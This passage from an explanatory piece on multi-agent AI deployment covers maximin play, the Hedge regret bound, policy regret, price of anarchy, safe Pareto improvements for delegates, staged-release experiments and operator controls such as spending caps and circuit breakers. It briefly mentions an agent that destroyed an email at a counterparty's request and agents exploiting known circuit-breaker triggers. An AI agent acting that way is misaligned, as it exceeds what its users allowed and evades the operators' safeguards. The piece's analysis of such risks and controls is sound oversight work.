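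Case reports also don't show what would have happened with other counterparties. The agent that reset its email might have worked for years without meeting anyone who asked it to destroy a message. The same sell program might have found enough buyers on a calmer day in 2010. A record without incidents has the same weakness. A German station could have used its pricing software for a year with no change in its margin, and nobody could have predicted from that record what would happen once the station across the road installed it too.

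Assad and colleagues could address both questions because their data included the stations where nothing changed, and because only some stations had rivals that adopted. Developers of language-model agents could make a similar comparison by releasing an agent in stages, recording results for users who did not yet have it, and noting which other agents each user's agent had met.

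## Guarantees that do not need a forecast of the others

Records from deployed agents show how an agent fared among the counterparties it met. A developer can also guarantee some results with any counterparties, though these guarantees are usually modest.

### Planning for the worst

An agent that joins queue B can promise a wait of 6 minutes, whatever the others do. Game theorists call joining B the *maximin* choice, the option whose lowest possible payoff is highest.

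*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country sends an army and either demands the desert or refrains. If both demand it, they go to war. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second demands | Second refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
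| First refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Refraining never brings less than 0 and demanding can bring −3, so the maximin choice is to refrain. But against a country that refrains nine times in ten, refraining earns only 0.9 on average, while demanding would earn 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. A rival that knows the other country always refrains will demand every time, which leaves the cautious country with its guaranteed minimum of 0.

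A maximin calculation doesn't require knowing what the others will do, but it does require a complete list of what they could do.

### Learning without regret

An agent that chooses many times can usually guarantee more than its maximin payoff. The guarantee is about its regret, the extra payoff that the best single option would have earned against the others' actual actions. With a *no-regret* method, average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the others do.

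The best-known no-regret method is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. It uses the full-memory learning rule that made the two queues chaotic, but with a much smaller intensity of choice, here called η. The agent gives each option a weight of exp(η × its total payoff so far) and chooses each with probability proportional to its weight.

With N options, T rounds and payoffs from 0 to 1, the regret is at most

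(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. The sum starts at N, and it ends no lower than exp(η × the best option's total), because that option's weight is part of it. In each round, the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds and dividing by η gives the bound. If η is too small, the agent is slow to leave bad options, and if it is too large, the agent overreacts to recent results. The best value is √(8 ln N / T), which gives

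regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2).

With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the regret is at most 33.9, or about 0.034 per round. This per-round limit grows slowly with the number of options, and 1,000 options would raise it only to 0.059. Four times as many rounds would halve the per-round limit.

In matching pennies, a matcher who uses the Hedge algorithm can guarantee a win rate without forecasting the opponent's next penny. Over 1,000 rounds, the matcher wins at least 48% of the rounds on average against any opponent, which is close to the maximin value of one half. If the opponent shows heads in 70% of the rounds, the guarantee rises to 68%.

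Language models don't follow Hedge by themselves, but a developer could use Hedge to choose each round among ten models or ten sets of instructions. Hedge requires the payoff that each of the ten would have earned, but the developer would normally see only the payoff of the one used. Exp3, a version of Hedge that works with only that payoff, needs about 40 times as many rounds to give the same guarantee with ten options.

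The guarantee also fails if the others' choices depend on the agent's current random draw. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent share their random numbers and so always join the same queue. They wait 10 minutes at A when B would have taken 6, or 6 minutes at B when A would have taken 0.1. Each copy is always in the slower queue, and its regret is at least 2.4 minutes per round, whatever probabilities the copies use. Giving each copy its own random numbers solves this.

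### Counterparties that react

Regret treats the others' actions as fixed, which can be badly misleading. For example, the internet provider grants a smaller share of requests the more an agent asks for. The best request, 25 dollars, saves the agent 6.25 dollars on average, because the provider grants 25% of such requests. At that fixed rate, asking for 50 dollars would have saved 12.50 dollars, so the agent has a regret of 6.25 dollars. If the agent does ask for 50 dollars, the provider grants nothing. No other request would have saved anything at a rate of zero, so the agent has no regret even though it saves nothing.

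*Policy regret* corrects this by counting how the others would have reacted. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it for a counterparty whose behaviour depends on the agent's last m strategies:

policy regret = T × max V(π, R(π)) − Σ V(πₜ, gₜ).

Here V(π, g) is the agent's expected payoff when it uses strategy π and the counterparty uses g, and the maximum is over the agent's strategies. R(π) is the response the counterparty settles on if the agent keeps using π. The strategies the two used in round t are πₜ and gₜ. The agent that asks for 25 dollars has no policy regret, and the one that asks for 50 has a policy regret of 6.25 dollars per request.

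Arora (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that an agent cannot always keep both regret and policy regret low. A prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat shows why. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If the agent cooperates in a share c of the rounds, tit-for-tat does too, and the agent averages 2 + c. Defecting every time against those same actions would have earned 2 + 2c, so its regret is c per round. Cooperating every time would have earned 3, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated every time too. The agent's policy regret is therefore 1 − c, and the two regrets always add up to 1.

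Arora also found that the conflict disappears if the counterparty uses a suitable no-regret method itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a counterparty learns to defect whatever the agent does, so the agent loses nothing by defecting too.

Low policy regret is only possible if counterparties eventually forget. Suppose a seller sets all its future prices according to an agent's first message. An agent that opens with the wrong message can never recover, and it has no way to know in advance which message is right. Even if the counterparty remembers only the last m rounds, the agent has to keep each strategy for m rounds before it sees the settled response, which slows learning.

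*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extended policy regret to Markov games. In one of its examples, the counterparty always gives the most harmful response to the agent's current strategy, so minimising policy regret results in the maximin strategy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that compares the agent with strategies that respond to the history of play, whereas Arora's definition compares it only with repeating one action.

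### How badly a group can do

A platform operator may care more about the group's total loss than about any one agent's. The *price of anarchy* is that total in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. At the two queues, the average wait is 6.0 minutes in equilibrium and 5.1 minutes at best, so the price of anarchy is 6.0/5.1, or about 1.18. Coordination could therefore cut the equilibrium wait by at most 15%.

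In 2005, George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved that this ratio never exceeds 2.5 in congestion games where waits rise in a straight line with the number of users. Let C be the total wait and C* the lowest possible total, and give each agent a place in the best arrangement. Now add up what each agent would wait if it alone moved to its place. This sum is at most

(5/3) × C* + (1/3) × C,

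because y(z + 1) ≤ (5y² + z²)/3 for all whole numbers y and z, which here are the numbers of users a queue has in the best arrangement and in the actual one. At an equilibrium, nobody gains by moving alone, so C is no larger than the sum. Rearranging gives C ≤ 2.5 × C*.

The same bound covers no-regret learners, as Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009. The limit on the sum holds in every round, whether or not the agents are in equilibrium. Apart from its regret, a no-regret learner waits no longer on average than if it had always used its place in the best arrangement. Adding this up over all agents and rounds again gives 2.5, plus a term that disappears as the regret does. The bound therefore holds for the average even if the agents' choices cycle or remain chaotic forever.

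For the two queues, however, the general bound is useless. It allows an average wait of 12.75 minutes, but the wait at A is only 10 minutes even at its most crowded. The bound is this loose because it must cover every game of its kind, including one in which three agents each wait 5 minutes in equilibrium although all three could have waited 2. If waits rose with the square of the number of users, the bound would be about 9.6 times the lowest possible average wait, rather than 2.5 times.

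A direct argument gives a better bound. Any agent could have used queue B every time and waited 6 minutes, so an agent that follows Hedge for 1,000 rounds waits at most about 6.2 minutes on average. This holds even if the other 99 agents behave foolishly or maliciously, whereas the bound of 2.5 requires every agent to have low regret. An operator who can give every agent a dependable alternative, such as a queue that never gets crowded, may therefore get a better guarantee from it than from the general theory.

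### Better instructions for delegates

In the desert game, each country can guarantee itself 0 by refraining, but it may hope for more and be unable to predict whether its demands would end in war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the countries leave the decision to delegates, who could be people or software agents. They look for new instructions to the delegates that leave both countries at least as well off as the original instructions would, however the delegates play. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

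In the full game, each country could also send its leader without an army. A delegate left to itself never does this, because having an army is better whatever the other country does. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Under the new instructions, both delegates must leave the army at home and treat a clash of demands as if it were a war worth −3 to each side, although a clash between two unarmed leaders is harmless to the countries themselves.

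| What the delegates choose | Countries' payoffs by default, with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another option whatever the other delegates do, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs. If both assumptions hold, the delegates demand the desert under the new instructions in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with armies, so the change can't leave any country worse off. If each delegate would have demanded with probability 1/4, as in the equilibrium where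 both randomise, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can tell that the change is safe without knowing that probability.

Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if one left its army at home unconditionally, the other could bring an army and take 5. Both countries therefore use the instruction "leave the army at home if the other side's instructions match these, and otherwise send it and demand". A country that deviates can get at most 0, so neither has a reason to deviate.

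The second assumption is doubtful for language models, whose choices often depend on wording. Suppose a delegate would have refrained with an army behind it but demands the desert when it knows no war can follow. If the other delegate demands it too, the payoffs change from 0 and 2 to 1 and 1, and the second country is worse off for having agreed to the new instructions. A developer could test for this by giving the same model both versions of the game many times. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can matter, but leave them out of their theory.

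The countries must also be able to see and trust each other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rely only on promises the others can tell have been broken by watching the game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the delegates are programs that first compute what they would do by default. If the result would be wasteful and both programs allow it, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both.

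Many games have no spare options like the unarmed ones, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow payments, including payments to outsiders. In one example, two players each either dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9; otherwise their payoffs total 6. They agree always to carry out an outcome worth 6 in total, and to use their choices in the game only to determine who pays whom. If both dare, they pay 24 to an outside investor, so that each still ends up with −9 and has the same incentives as before.

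The investor buys this contract in advance, and the players split the price. An investor who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, so each player could gain about 0.33 for certain. The investor still has to forecast what the players will do, but is an outsider who cannot influence the game and has no bargaining position to protect.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. When the players could pay each other, safe improvements existed far more often than under earlier methods. But payments made it harder to agree on one improvement when several existed, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make binding commitments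 that rule out such agreements before anyone proposes one.

A third party can use the same reasoning to choose which game others will play, as in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). For example, a marketplace operator could sometimes show that one set of rules is better for everybody than another without knowing which equilibrium the agents would reach under either.

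### Experiments when agents affect one another

To learn how an agent will do among its real counterparties, a developer must release it to some users and measure the results. The usual method is to give the new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. The comparison is unreliable if the two groups affect each other, which statisticians call *interference*.

Suppose all one hundred agents at the two queues use B and wait 6 minutes, and a new version always uses A. In a trial, ten agents get the new version and wait 1 minute, which is 5 minutes less than the others. If every agent gets the new version, they all wait 10 minutes, which is 4 minutes more than before. The trial correctly measured what one user gains while most others keep the old version, but the developer needed to know what happens when everyone changes.

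To find that out, the developer can randomise whole groups that don't affect each other. With twenty separate computing services, it could give the new version to every user of ten services, and would then find waits of 10 minutes against 6. With a single service, it can switch everyone between the versions in randomly chosen periods, which is called a *switchback* experiment. Neither design needs assumptions about how the counterparties choose.

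Both designs assume that the groups or periods are separate. Agents that can move between services would break this assumption, as would counterparties that remember last week's prices. Slow reactions are also a problem. Switching pricing software on and off daily would have missed its effect on margins at German petrol stations, because the effect took about a year to appear.

Randomising groups also takes more users, because members of a group tend to have similar results. If each group has m members whose results have a correlation of ρ, the experiment is only as precise as one with

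(number of users) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent users. With twenty groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 users count as about 183.

The developer can learn more by giving the new version to a different share of users in each group. At the queues, this would show that the wait with the new version is 1 minute when 10% of agents have it, 5 minutes when 50% do, and longer than with the old version when more than 60% do.

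A staged release raises the share of agents running the new version step by step in one population and stops if something goes wrong. It limits how many users a failure can reach if the developer notices the failure and can reverse it before the next step. But success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. When half the agents at the queues have the new version, those agents still wait less than the others, and the average wait has fallen from 6 minutes to 5.5. A developer who then released it to everyone would push the average to 10. The developer therefore needs to be as cautious in the last steps as in the first, and each step has to last long enough for counterparties to respond.

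### Controls in the Australian framework

The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 offers a menu of controls that depends on who governs the agents. The framework "does not prescribe specific controls", so an organisation chooses from the menu according to the possible harm and the cost. The table lists some of them.

| Setting | Who can act | Controls on the menu |
|---|---|---|
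| One organisation runs all the agents | That organisation | Fixed formats for messages between agents; caps on spending and on the number of helper agents; a way to return to an earlier state; tests that start with few agents and few permitted actions |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Each organisation, and whoever sets or runs the shared rules | Delays before transactions take effect; cancellation periods; quotas on shared resources; automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers; joint testing; tests against simulated counterparties |
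| Open environment with no central authority | Mainly each organisation, for its own agents | Treating every counterparty as untrusted; a narrow set of tools; limits on exposure to unknown counterparties; hard limits on how often an agent acts and how much it uses |

Limits on an organisation's own agents come closest to a guarantee. An agent that can spend no more than 200 dollars cannot waste more than that, whatever its counterparties do. But a thousand such agents could waste 200,000 dollars unless the organisation also caps their total spending. Like the maximin choice, tight limits have a drawback, and Reid and colleagues accept that they make an agent far less flexible.

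Someone has to choose the level that triggers a circuit breaker, which Reid and colleagues call difficult. If the level is too low, the breaker stops harmless activity, and if it is too high, damage occurs before the breaker trips. Choosing it well therefore takes some knowledge of how the group normally behaves, though less than forecasting each agent would. For breakers that protect shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger secret so that agents cannot exploit it.

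Reid and colleagues suggest delaying transactions to give people time to step in and to dampen feedback between agents. A delay does give people that time, but it can make the feedback worse. At the two queues, agents with full memory settle as long as β is below about 0.83. If each decision takes effect one round late, they settle only if β is below about 0.42, because they keep reacting to a crowd that earlier decisions have already begun to disperse. An operator should test a delay before relying on it to calm a market.

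Cancellation periods help only until the other side has acted on the deal, for example by shipping the goods. In open environments, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has yet brought the operators together to agree on a joint halt, and that whether the law would protect an operator that triggered one is unclear.
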